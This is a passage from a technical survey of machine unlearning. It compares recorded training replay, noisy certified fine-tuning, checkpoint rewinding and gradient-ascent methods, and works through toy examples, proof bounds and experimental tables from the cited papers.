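| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 58.7 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
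| Llama2-13B | 61.4 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.5 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

The largest drop on a single test was 3.3 points, for Llama2-7B on a test of truthfulness. But these tests are a weak measure of how much accuracy is lost by using S3T, because fine-tuning itself raised the average scores by only 1 to 2.5 points. A task that depends heavily on the private data would measure the loss better. Accuracy also falls as deletions switch off more layers.

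*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes two related designs. LMEraser divides private data among separately tuned prompts, and a method by Muresanu and colleagues adapts the model through examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. Like S3T, both change how the model learns from private data so that deletion takes little compute, and neither removes what the model learned in pre-training.

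### Recording a run and replaying it

In the same paper, revised in August 2026, X trains a single model in the ordinary way but records every choice that affects the result. For each small group of examples that the GPU processes together, it stores a 32-byte entry containing the seed, the learning rate, the update number and some error-detection data. A separate file lists the examples in order.

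For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the whole record takes up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. It is small because it contains the choices made during training, not the resulting weights. DeltaGrad's records would take up terabytes for a network with only 11 million weights.

A deletion then works as follows:

1. Remove the forgotten examples from the stored training data.
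2. Find the first update that used any of them, and load the latest checkpoint from before it.
3. Repeat all the later updates with the recorded order, seeds and learning rates. Wherever a forgotten example would have come up, insert a dummy example whose loss counts as zero.

The replay skips any update that would consist only of dummies, because AdamW can change the weights even when the gradient is zero, through weight decay and its running averages of earlier gradients.

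X compared each replay with a separate run that started from the same checkpoint and gave the forgotten examples zero weight. All the weights and the optimizer's state matched to the last bit.

| Model | Deleted data | Numbers compared | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | Four forget sets, from 0.1% to 5% | 162,322,944 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 TOFU examples | 1,498,482,688 | 0 |
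| Pythia 2.8B | A random 5% | 2,775,208,960 | 0 |

This result is expected in theory, because two deterministic runs that start from the same weights and receive the same inputs must end at the same weights. In practice, Summers and Dinneen showed that rounding differences alone can make two runs produce different networks, so the experiments are useful evidence that developers can control these differences at the scale of billions of weights. The experiments don't rule out a mistake in the training code, because both runs used largely the same code.

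#### One GPU

X ran each experiment on a single GPU with fixed software and deterministic settings, and does not claim that a replay would match on different hardware. Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Epoch AI. The GPUs combine their results over a network, so a replay would also have to reproduce the order in which they combine them. Using one GPU to avoid this problem is not feasible at that scale, since 246 million H100-hours of computation would take a single H100 about 28,000 years.

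The three models were also already pre-trained, and X recorded only less than an hour of further training for each. The replays can delete examples from that further training but not from the original pre-training. Developers generally can't use the method unless they kept a record of the training and a suitable checkpoint.

#### An exact deletion with little visible effect

X deleted the 400 TOFU examples from the Llama model, then tested how strongly the model still preferred correct answers about the forgotten authors to wrong ones. The distribution of scores barely changed. At any cutoff, the share of scores below it changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

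The weights match those of the masked run exactly, so the deletion succeeded despite these scores. The model may never have learned much about these authors, since its learning rate peaked at only one ten-millionth. X didn't test the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much it had to forget. An approximate method that changed these scores a lot would have ended up further from the exact result.

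### Which retraining run is the target

A replay needs a precise rule for what happens to the place of a deleted example. The taxi company can delete trip D from the epoch that starts with C and D in at least three ways:

| Rule | Mini-batches | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking: leave trip D's place empty and still divide by two | C and a blank, then A and B | 0.5875 |
| Filtering: divide by the number of trips left | C, then A and B | 0.625 |
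| Repacking: move the later trips forward | C and A, then B | 0.92 |

All three runs use the same three trips in the same order, with the same starting weight and learning rate. Each is a reasonable version of "training without trip D", so even a fixed seed doesn't determine a single retrained model.

X uses masking. On Pythia 160M, it also ran filtering and repacking from the same checkpoints and measured how far each run's final weights were from those of the masked run.

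| Forget set | Share of updates replayed | Distance with filtering | Distance with repacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, early in training | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 1%, in the middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 1%, late in training | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| Random 5% | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The distances for filtering are surprisingly large. X's training code adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so a missing example doesn't change the weight given to the others. If filtering used the same rule, it should have produced the same updates as masking in exact arithmetic. The difference probably comes from rounding, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when a batch is smaller. Removing 20 examples early in training led to almost the same distance as removing 1,013 at random, which also suggests that later updates enlarged a small initial difference.

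None of these distances shows that one rule unlearns better than another. X argues that a developer should name the target before claiming to have reached it exactly. Repacking is the natural choice for matching what an independent retraining run would give, and masking is better for showing that only the deleted data changed.

The choice also affects whether a replay counts as exact unlearning under the definition that compares distributions. The Pythia runs had 1,266 updates, and masking keeps that number unless an update loses all its examples. Ordinary training on the remaining 95% of the data would take about 1,203 updates. Masked and ordinary retraining are therefore different random procedures, and the models they produce may not have the same distribution. A masked replay is exact only relative to the masked run the developer declared as its target.

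The record can create a privacy problem because it still lists the identifiers of the deleted examples, which might reveal who asked for deletion. X recommends replacing these identifiers with coded markers. The built-in checks detect accidental damage, but a company that wanted to cheat could evade them by replacing both the record and the values used to check it.

### How much of the run a replay repeats

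Suppose training makes one pass over the data, and m examples at random positions have to be deleted. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches, which all have the same average length. The first forgotten example therefore comes up, on average, after about 1/(m + 1) of the run. Even with a checkpoint saved at exactly the right moment, the replay has to repeat the rest:

expected share ≈ m/(m + 1)

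If the deleted examples are placed at random in the training order, the expected share of training to replay is 50% for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.9% for the 1,013 that X deleted from Pythia 2.8B. In that experiment, the first deleted example appeared at update 2, and the only earlier checkpoint was the starting one. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. For the Llama model, the replay took 1,715 seconds and the original training took 1,723.

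Training for several epochs makes this worse, because every example comes up in the first epoch. With E epochs, the first forgotten example appears after only 1/(E(m + 1)) of the run on average, so the replay has to repeat

1 − 1/(E(m + 1))

SISA adds the slices of a shard to training one at a time, so most examples first appear partway through, even though training takes many epochs. When a shard has many slices, the stages that use only the first fraction u of them account for u² of its training. Retraining starts from the checkpoint saved before the first forgotten example appeared. If m forgotten examples are placed at random in the shard, the expected share of its training that must be repeated is 1 − 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)).

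| Forgotten examples | One pass | Five epochs | 182 epochs | Many slices, one shard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.7% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.97% | 99.6% |

Slicing helps a lot with one deletion request but hardly at all with 20 in the same shard. Sharding stays useful for more requests, because all the models need retraining only once requests have reached every shard, but it reduces accuracy.

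Replays take much less computation if the forgotten examples all came late in training. In X's experiment, forgetting the late 1% required repeating only 40.8% of the updates. A developer could therefore train last on the data that people are most likely to withdraw, though this would also change the model.

Recording a training run overcomes the problems of randomness, path dependence and non-convexity, because developers can replay the updates whatever the shape of the loss. Replaying them is still expensive. If Grok 4 had been trained in a single recorded pass that developers could replay exactly, deleting one randomly placed example would cost about $245 million on average, and deleting 20 together would cost about $467 million.

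## Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding

Replaying a recorded training run gives an exact result but often repeats almost the whole run. Certified unlearning can stop sooner because it allows a small difference from the reference model, as long as random noise hides it. Two such methods have proofs for non-convex losses. One adds noise while fine-tuning the original model on the retain set. The other returns to a checkpoint from partway through training, continues on the retain set, and adds noise at the end.

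### Hiding the difference in many small steps

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, propose the following procedure:

1. *Clip* the original weights: if the weight vector is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on a mini-batch from the retain set, and clip it to length C₁ in the same way.
3. Take a step against the clipped gradient and add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight.
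4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps.
5. Fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise.

The last step can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses only the noisy weights and the retain set.

Suppose the taxi company has two possible histories. In one, it trained on all four trips and starts with w = 2.4. In the other, it never had trip D and starts with w = 2. An observer who sees only the final weight tries to work out which history is true. The observer's evidence grows with (gap/noise)². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a single noisy step has to hide the whole gap of 0.4, and the evidence is 1. With ten noisy steps, each has to hide only a tenth of the gap, so each adds 0.01 and the total is 0.1.

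The gradient steps in between can push the two histories apart again, but not if the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. In its setting, the evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/K over K noisy steps, or exponentially if the loss is *strongly convex* (curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction). On a non-convex loss, a hump can widen the gap. With clipping, two gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so one step widens the gap by at most 2ηC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. Koloskova and colleagues therefore need no assumption about curvature or smoothness.

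They prove that the procedure is certified, for ε below 3 log(1/δ), if the noise at each step has standard deviation

σ = 3√(log(1/δ)) · (C₀ + ηC₁T) / (ε√T)

More steps spread the initial gap more thinly but give the gradients more chances to widen it. The noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁). This table uses ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, C₀ = 1 and ηC₁ = 0.01:

| Noisy steps | Noise per step | Noise built up over all steps |
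| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 112 |

The simplest alternative is to clip the original weights and add noise once, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 9.7. Koloskova and colleagues emphasize that their method needs much less noise per step, but the noise adds up to more than this one-time amount, and the gradient steps can do little to undo its effect. Over 100 steps, the clipped gradients can move the whole weight vector by a distance of at most 1, while the noise moves each weight by about 20. A second version of the theorem includes weight decay, which shrinks both the earlier noise and the original weights.

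Koloskova and colleagues also propose clipping the weights after every step instead of clipping the gradients. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor. If ε = 1 and the clipping length equals the noise's standard deviation, the factor is 0.51, so 18 steps reduce δ from 1 to below 0.00001.

### What the certificate compares

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a model trained on the retain set alone and then put through the same clipping, noise and fine-tuning. Nobody has to run this reference procedure, which exists only for the proof. *Descend or Rewind?* calls the guarantee weaker than one based on ordinary retraining, because the unlearned model only has to resemble a noisy version of the retrained model.

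A taxi company could satisfy this definition with ε = 0 by setting w to 0 after every deletion request, because the reference procedure would also end at 0. Retraining would instead give w = 2. The definition protects the passenger who asked for deletion, but it doesn't ensure that the model works well.

The proof assumes only one thing about the two starting models, that they are at most 2C₀ apart after clipping. This is true of any two models, including one whose weights are all zero, so the certificate limits the influence of everything the original model learned, from the retain set as well as the forget set. Suppose the procedure reaches a target accuracy within ten epochs in 95% of runs that start from the original model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it must also reach that accuracy within ten epochs in at least 86% of runs that start from all-zero weights. The original model can therefore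 contribute very little, and any large saving over retraining must come from something else, such as a good scale for the starting weights.

Chien and colleagues describe the same problem in the convex setting. Using the width of the allowed region as the starting gap would make their guarantee too weak to show any advantage over retraining. They instead calculate the maximum distance between two models trained on slightly different data, which is much smaller. Their method needed only 2% as many gradient computations as earlier gradient-based methods for similar accuracy, but the distance calculation relies on convexity.

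### Results on small networks

Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with about 4,000 weights on handwritten digits and one with 20,000 on CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data. They used fewer than 100 noisy steps, often ten or fewer, and spent the rest of the computing budget on ordinary fine-tuning. This table gives the number of epochs needed to reach three levels of accuracy on CIFAR-10:

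| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving over retraining shrinks from up to half at 30% accuracy to about a quarter at 50%. Even 50% is low for CIFAR-10, where Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer networks reached about 90%. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot in detail, the noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about an epoch.

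The experiments are meant to satisfy ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, but the noise listed for clipped gradients is too small. One CIFAR-10 setting uses a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.1, so two clipped models can start 0.2 apart. Weight decay reduces this gap to 0.16, and the clipped gradients can add 0.2, for a total of 0.36. Masking that gap requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.34, but the listed value is 0.255. At that level, the bound guarantees only an ε of about 7, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of roughly 1,000 instead of 2.7.

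Other listed settings for clipped gradients also use too little noise, by the same factor of about five. When Koloskova and colleagues tighten ε from 1 to 0.1, they raise the noise only 3.2-fold, but their formula requires a tenfold increase. The noise in the "added once" column is correct for ε = 1, so that method had to meet a much stricter standard than the method that outperformed it.

In another test, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on public photographs and trained three new layers on top of it, which makes the loss non-convex. On CIFAR-10, unlearning in these layers reached 85% accuracy in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining them. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 epochs to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with ε = 50.

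### Going back to a checkpoint

A smaller starting gap would require less noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) reduces the gap by returning to an earlier point in training. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent, saving a checkpoint K steps before the end, and adds Gaussian noise to the final weights before using the model. After a deletion request, the developer loads the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds noise again.

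Rewinding with noise can start from a checkpoint that the forget set has already influenced, so the same checkpoint works for any deletion, but the noise has to mask the influence that remains. Exact replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first forgotten example.

On the loss with two valleys, rewinding helps only if the developer goes back far enough. Training starts at w = 0.1, and the forget example moves w left, toward the wrong valley. With η = 0.01, w falls below zero after about 40 steps. From an earlier checkpoint, descent on the retain loss leads to +1, as retraining does. From any later one, it leads to −1, the wrong minimum that fine-tuning from the final weights would also reach. In a run of 1,000 steps, the developer would therefore have to repeat about 96% of training to end in the right valley. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that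 real networks are also most sensitive early in training.

#### The noise the proof requires

Mu and Klabjan compare the unlearned model with actual retraining, from the same starting weights and with the same noise at the end. Their proof follows the gap between the original run and the retraining run. Up to the checkpoint, the forget set adds to the gap at every step, and humps in the loss can enlarge what is already there. After the checkpoint both runs use only the retain set, so nothing new is added, but the existing gap can still grow. For ε up to 1, the required noise is

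σ = (2mG/(nLε)) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)) · h(K)

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

Here n is the number of training examples and m is the number to forget. G is an upper bound on the length of any example's gradient, and L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. The loss can be non-convex but must be smooth, so Mu and Klabjan replaced the ReLUs in their networks with a smooth alternative.

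One of their networks has 136,386 weights and predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than a week. They report n = 94,449, G = 0.5946, L = 0.2065 and η = 0.01, and training took about 3,600 steps. For forgetting 1% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives:

| Share of training repeated | Standard deviation of the noise on each weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 505 |
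| 50% | 475 |
| 90% | 249 |
| 99% | 34 |
| 100% | 0 |

Repeating half of the training lowers the noise needed to forget a single record by only 6%, to about 0.48 per weight. Across the whole network, this noise forms a vector of length 179, yet *Descend or Rewind?* reports that limiting the network's weight vector to a length of 10 barely affects its performance.

These figures may be too low. Mu and Klabjan estimate L by sampling 100 points near the trained weights, and the largest value in a sample can only underestimate the true limit. Their printed formula for L also inverts the correct ratio, dividing the change in the weights by the change in the gradient. If their code follows this formula, L is at least 4.8 and the required noise is vastly larger.

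Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that the noise falls very slowly with more rewinding and that their models are reasonably accurate only at very high ε. They treat ε in this range as a relative setting without a specific theoretical meaning, and say the same of the other certified methods they tested. For their main comparisons, they gave every certified method a fixed noise of 0.01. On the hospital network, with 74% of training repeated, this noise corresponds to an ε of about 36 million under their distance bound.

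#### Rewinding without a useful certificate

Rewinding looks much better as a practical method. Mu and Klabjan trained a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights to classify the gender of 100 celebrities from 32,000 photographs, then deleted all the photographs of a few celebrities, about 2% of the data. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other.

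| Model | AUC on forget set | AUC on test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Fine-tuned from the final weights | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Rewound 7%, no noise | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Rewound 44%, no noise | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| Rewound 74%, no noise | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Rewound 74%, noise of 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Retrained, no noise | 0.946 | 0.984 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the forget set's score, but rewinding by 44% brought it close to the retrained model's. The trend isn't smooth, since rewinding by 26% gave a score of 0.883. These are single runs, so their results vary by chance. Adding noise moved the 74% model further from the retrained one on both measures.

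Mu and Klabjan count lower scores on the forget set and weaker membership inference attacks as better unlearning, and by that standard the noisy models unlearn better. But an attack that compared each model's outputs before and after unlearning scored 0.81 even against the retrained model, probably because the deleted celebrities differ from the people used for comparison. Against the 74% model, the attack scored 0.81 without noise and 0.72 with it, so noise made the attack weaker than it was against the retrained model.

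The time savings also depend on which training method rewinding is compared with. Training took 4.57 hours, and rewinding by 44% took 2.06. The theory requires a constant learning rate and very large mini-batches, which make training slow. Mu and Klabjan trained a similar network with the Adam optimizer for their comparison with Zhang and colleagues' damped Newton step. That training took 0.58 hours, and the network reached a test AUC of 0.986. Retraining it from scratch would take less time than rewinding the first network by 19%, which took 0.91 hours.

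### Descending compared with rewinding

Fine-tuning from the final weights is sometimes called "descending". *Descend or Rewind?* extends the theory of both descending and rewinding from full gradients to mini-batches. The proof compares an original run with a retraining run that uses the same mini-batches wherever possible, with only the forgotten examples replaced. The random choices then largely cancel out, so the proof can bound the average gap between the unlearned and retrained weights.

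For rewinding, how this bound grows depends on the loss. The table shows the case where the developer unlearns 1% of the data and repeats the last half of training, with η = 0.01, G = 1, L = 1 and, for the strongly convex loss, a curvature of at least 0.1.

| Training steps | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.10 | 416 |
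| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

The strongly convex column uses the lemma behind the theorem because the printed theorem has an extra factor of η/2. The bound in that column eventually falls as runs get longer, because the repeated half has more time to shrink the gap. On a convex loss the bound grows linearly. It grows exponentially on a non-convex loss because the proof has to allow for every step enlarging the gap as much as the curvature permits. The gap doesn't grow that fast in real runs, and a simple limit on the length of the weight vector can give a tighter guarantee, as it can for Zhang and colleagues' bound.

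Randomness also increases the noise needed. The certificate has to hold for all but a fraction δ of runs, and a small average gap doesn't rule out a large gap in a few of them. For rewinding, this multiplies the noise by 1/δ, which is 100,000 for δ = 0.00001. In the first row of the table, even a convex loss would then need noise of about 4,800 per weight.

*Descend or Rewind?* proves a certificate for descending only when the loss is strongly convex. In that case the multiplier is 1/√δ, or about 316, and the gap shrinks with further descent until only the effect of mini-batch randomness remains. The proof relies on both models approaching the single minimum of the retain loss, so it doesn't apply to a loss with many minima. Descending may take as many steps as retraining if the starting weights happen to be good, while rewinding always takes fewer.

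The experiments use the same two tasks, without noise. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the weights toward the retrained model. Descending moved them away from both the original and the retrained model and improved performance on all the data, including the forget set. On the celebrity photographs, descending barely changed the model, which fits Block and colleagues' point that the gradient on the retain set can be almost zero from the start. Rewinding lowered performance on the forget set but left the distance to the retrained weights about the same.

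A separate test on the hospital data compares rewinding with noisy fine-tuning at ε = 10 million and δ = 0.2, values at which neither method's certificate gives a useful guarantee. Rewinding, which repeated 35% of training, gave an AUC of 0.726 on the forget set, and noisy fine-tuning for the same number of steps gave 0.753. The paper counts the lower figure in favor of rewinding, but noisy fine-tuning came closer to the retrained model, which scored 0.752. The original model also scored 0.753, so by this measure there was almost nothing to unlearn.

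### Checkpoints, retained data and larger models

Rewinding requires a checkpoint, but Mu and Klabjan say developers usually save some. One copy of the weights is enough, whereas Qiao and colleagues' method needs a vector for every training example. If no checkpoint exists, Mu and Klabjan propose running gradient descent backward. Each reverse step finds the weights that an ordinary step would have turned into the current ones. The step has a unique solution if η is below 1/L, but the method works only if the original training used plain gradient descent. It also uses the full training set, so the developer has to run it before deleting any data.

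Both methods use the retain set, which a developer may no longer have in full. For noisy fine-tuning, missing data is mainly a problem for accuracy. The proof by Koloskova and colleagues holds for any update rule that ignores the forget set and clips its steps, so a developer could fine-tune on part of the retain set or on public data and keep the guarantee. Rewinding is less flexible because its reference is retraining on the whole retain set.

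Model size is a harder problem, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method may scale poorly to models with very many weights. If a network grows while its typical weight stays the same size, the length of the weight vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. C₀ has to grow at the same rate to leave the original weights intact, and so does the noise on each weight, which is proportional to C₀. With the best number of steps, no weight decay, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the built-up noise is about 2,900 times the size of a typical weight in a network with 20,000 weights, and about 68,000 times in one with 11 million. Koloskova and colleagues avoided part of this problem in many settings by clipping the original weights to a total length of 0.1 or less, which discards most of what the model had learned.

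*Descend or Rewind?* suggests combining the two approaches by taking noisy, clipped steps from an earlier checkpoint. If the developer also clipped the gradients during the original training, the gap at the checkpoint could grow by at most 2ηC₁ per step, which is linear instead of exponential growth. An early checkpoint would then need less noise than the final weights, but the developer would have to repeat more of the training.

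## Gradient ascent on a random forget set

After a deletion request, noisy fine-tuning and rewinding train only on the retain set. Many faster methods also use the forget set and raise the loss on it by gradient ascent. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that these methods fail because the two sets have so much in common that making a model worse on one also makes it worse on the other. This obstacle is missing from the usual list.

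They study plain gradient ascent, SCRUB and *descent-ascent*, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

### How a retrained model does on forgotten data

For a retrained model, a forget set chosen at random works like a test set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its accuracy on new data by ε or more with probability at most

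2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. For the 4,250 images in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, the chance of a gap of three percentage points or more is below 0.1%.

The two sets come from the same distribution, so they share patterns that a model can learn. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call the sets statistically dependent, but "overlap" is a better word because they treat the examples as independent draws in their proof.

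They also claim, too strongly, that unlearning a random set is impossible without degrading the model. Networks usually do much better on their training images than on new ones, so accuracy on the forget set has to fall. In Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, retraining lowered forget-set accuracy steeply but barely changed test accuracy. According to the proof, forget-set accuracy should fall to the level of test accuracy, but nothing in gradient ascent makes it stop there.

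### A failure on a convex loss

The simplest model in the paper is a form of logistic regression. Suppose the taxi company has 1,000 trips, half to the airport and half within the city, and predicts whether passengers pay by card. All the airport passengers paid by card, and none of the city passengers did. The model has one weight for each group, and a larger weight means more confidence in that group's correct answer. The loss on a trip is e^(−w), where w is its group's weight, and each weight also has a penalty of (λ/2)w², with λ = 0.1. Both terms are convex, so the training and retraining losses each have a single minimum.

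Descent-ascent instead minimizes

(average loss on the retain set) − (average loss on the forget set) + penalty

Let p be the airport trips' share of all the data, p_R their share of the retain set and p_F their share of the forget set. Setting the slope to zero gives the airport weight for each procedure:

original: w·e^w = p/λ

retrained: w·e^w = p_R/λ

descent-ascent: w·e^w = (p_R − p_F)/λ

If the company deletes 100 random trips, about 50 of them will be airport trips, give or take five.

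| Airport trips deleted | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 1.327 | 1.333 | 0.380 |
| 50 | 1.327 | 1.327 | 0 |
| 55 | 1.327 | 1.320 | No minimum |

With 50 airport trips deleted, the model should stay the same, because the other 450 contain the same information. Descent-ascent subtracts the average loss on the deleted trips from the average loss on the remaining ones. These averages are identical, so they cancel and leave only the penalty, which pulls both weights to zero and makes the model's predictions no better than guessing.

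With 45, airport trips make up slightly more of the remaining data, so retraining raises their weight a little. Descent-ascent lowers it from the first step, so stopping early doesn't help. With 55, descent-ascent first moves the weight in the right direction, but the weight soon passes 1.320 and never stops falling.

None of the four obstacles is present in the 50-trip case. Every loss is convex, including the combined one, and the model has only two weights. Neither the seed nor the order of the data affects where the minimum is. In the 55-trip case the combined loss is not convex, but only because the method subtracts one convex loss from another.

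Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude from this model that doing nothing is better than descent-ascent. Their proof covers a group only if its share of the forget set is no larger than, and not far below, its share of the retain set. They describe deleting part of a single group. That group then makes up the whole forget set, so the proof applies only if all the retained data also belong to it.

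### Subtracting the forget set twice

The loss on the full data includes the forget set once. Retraining takes it out, and descent-ascent then subtracts it again. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write this family of methods as minimizing

(retain loss) − ρ · (forget loss)

Retraining corresponds to ρ = 0, and the original model to ρ = −1. In the ridge regression with trips (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), deleting the third trip gives w = (8 − 21ρ)/(6 − 9ρ):

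| ρ | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| −1 (original) | 1.93 |
| 0 (retrained) | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | −1.67 |
| 2/3 or more | No minimum |

With one weight and one forgotten example, their formula for the distance from the retrained weight reduces to

ρxe / (H − ρx²)

where x is the forgotten input, e the retrained model's error on it and H the curvature of the retain loss. Here x = 3, e = −3 and H = 6, so ρ = 0.1 gives −0.18. The damage is larger if the retrained model predicts the forgotten example badly, or if the retained data say little about inputs like it.

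On a convex loss, further training on the retain set alone would repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a small non-convex example where it doesn't. Fourteen points sit at four positions, and the developer deletes two of the four points at one position. Because the deleted points overlap with the two that remain there, descent-ascent cancels the influence of those two. The model moves to a minimum that fits the other ten points and gets those two wrong, whereas retraining gets 11 of the 12 retained points right. Because the loss is non-convex, further training on the retain set can't move the model out of the worse minimum.

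### Nine forget sets

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10. They used nine forget sets from *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024). Three contain 10, 100 and 500 random images, and the other six contain images with related, strong effects on the network's predictions. They tried 35 settings for gradient ascent and 48 each for descent-ascent and SCRUB. For every setting, they compared how strongly 100 unlearned networks and 100 retrained ones favored the correct class for each image.

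Most runs either barely changed the network or broke it, and SCRUB's result stayed close to the original. On a set of the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On another set, some descent-ascent runs came closer to retraining without breaking the network, but they used about 25% as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

Gradient ascent appeared to work on ten random images when the learning rate and stopping time were right. A developer could find those settings only by comparing the results with retrained networks. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. Each image has its own target, and images reach their best point at different stages, as Shi and Wang also argue.

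These experiments show that ascent is unreliable, but they don't isolate overlap as the cause. A random forget set resembles the retain set about as closely as any set can, yet the influential images were harder to unlearn than a random set. Removing influential images also changes the retrained network more, which could explain the difference. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues leave open which correlations do the most harm.

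### Why some examples are harder to forget

Difficulty also varies between forget sets of the same size under one network and one training procedure. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), tested two explanations, using forget sets of 3,000 images. They scored each method by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained model's:

(1 − gap on forget set) · (1 − gap on retain set) · (1 − gap on test set)

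One explanation is *memorization*. An image's memorization score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. If those are 99% and 36%, the score is 0.63. Images with low scores need almost no unlearning, because the original and retrained models already classify them similarly. Most methods had more difficulty unlearning highly memorized images. Methods that train on wrong labels showed the reverse pattern, because they sharply reduce accuracy on the images to be forgotten, which is correct only if the retrained model also classifies those images poorly.

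Zhao and colleagues used this to improve unlearning on a mixed set with equal numbers of low, medium and high scores. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retain set achieved a result of 0.849 when applied to the whole set at once and 0.937 when applied to the three groups in turn. The result was 0.965 when they left the low group alone, used fine-tuning for the medium group and used the relabeling method SalUn for the high group.

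The other explanation is that the network's internal representations of the forget set and the retained data overlap. Zhao and colleagues measure this overlap by dividing the spread of representations within the two sets by the distance of the sets' centers from the overall center. On CIFAR-10, their low-, medium- and high-overlap forget sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method, including those without gradient ascent, did worse at high overlap. But the three forget sets contained different images, so other differences between them may have contributed.

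A high score also doesn't always mean unlearning is hard. A random forget set and its retain set have nearly the same center, so 3,000 random images would score about 12,000. Yet in Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, fine-tuning matched the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set.

#### Two meanings of "forgetting"

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about memorization. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that a ResNet-18 had to memorize more, then ran descent-ascent. After 250 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.14 with the most noise and 0.18 with the least, though results varied widely between runs. They argue that memorized details differ from image to image, so the retain set constrains the network less.

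The two results are compatible because Chang and Khanna count a rising loss as forgetting, while Zhao and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. The loss on a memorized image can rise easily even if the model's output on that image still has to change more to match the retrained model's.

The same distinction matters for Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, who unlearned images one at a time with four methods. They found four signs of difficulty:

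- how much the model's general performance suffers
- how far the weights move
- how many steps unlearning takes
- how well the image's traces survive a membership inference test

An image's distance from the decision boundary and its similarity to the remaining data didn't predict difficulty.

These four signs describe difficulty more than they explain it, since a developer can measure them only after unlearning. The strongest sign, test accuracy, had a rank correlation of 0.9996 with the success score for gradient ascent on house numbers, but that score already includes the change in test predictions. The signs also depend on the unlearning method more than Rizwan and colleagues suggest. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, the correlation between test accuracy and the success score was −0.33.

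Their success score increases with the change in the prediction for the forgotten image and doesn't compare the result with a retrained model. An ordinary image that every network classifies correctly would count as hard to unlearn, although it needs no unlearning by Zhao and colleagues' standard.

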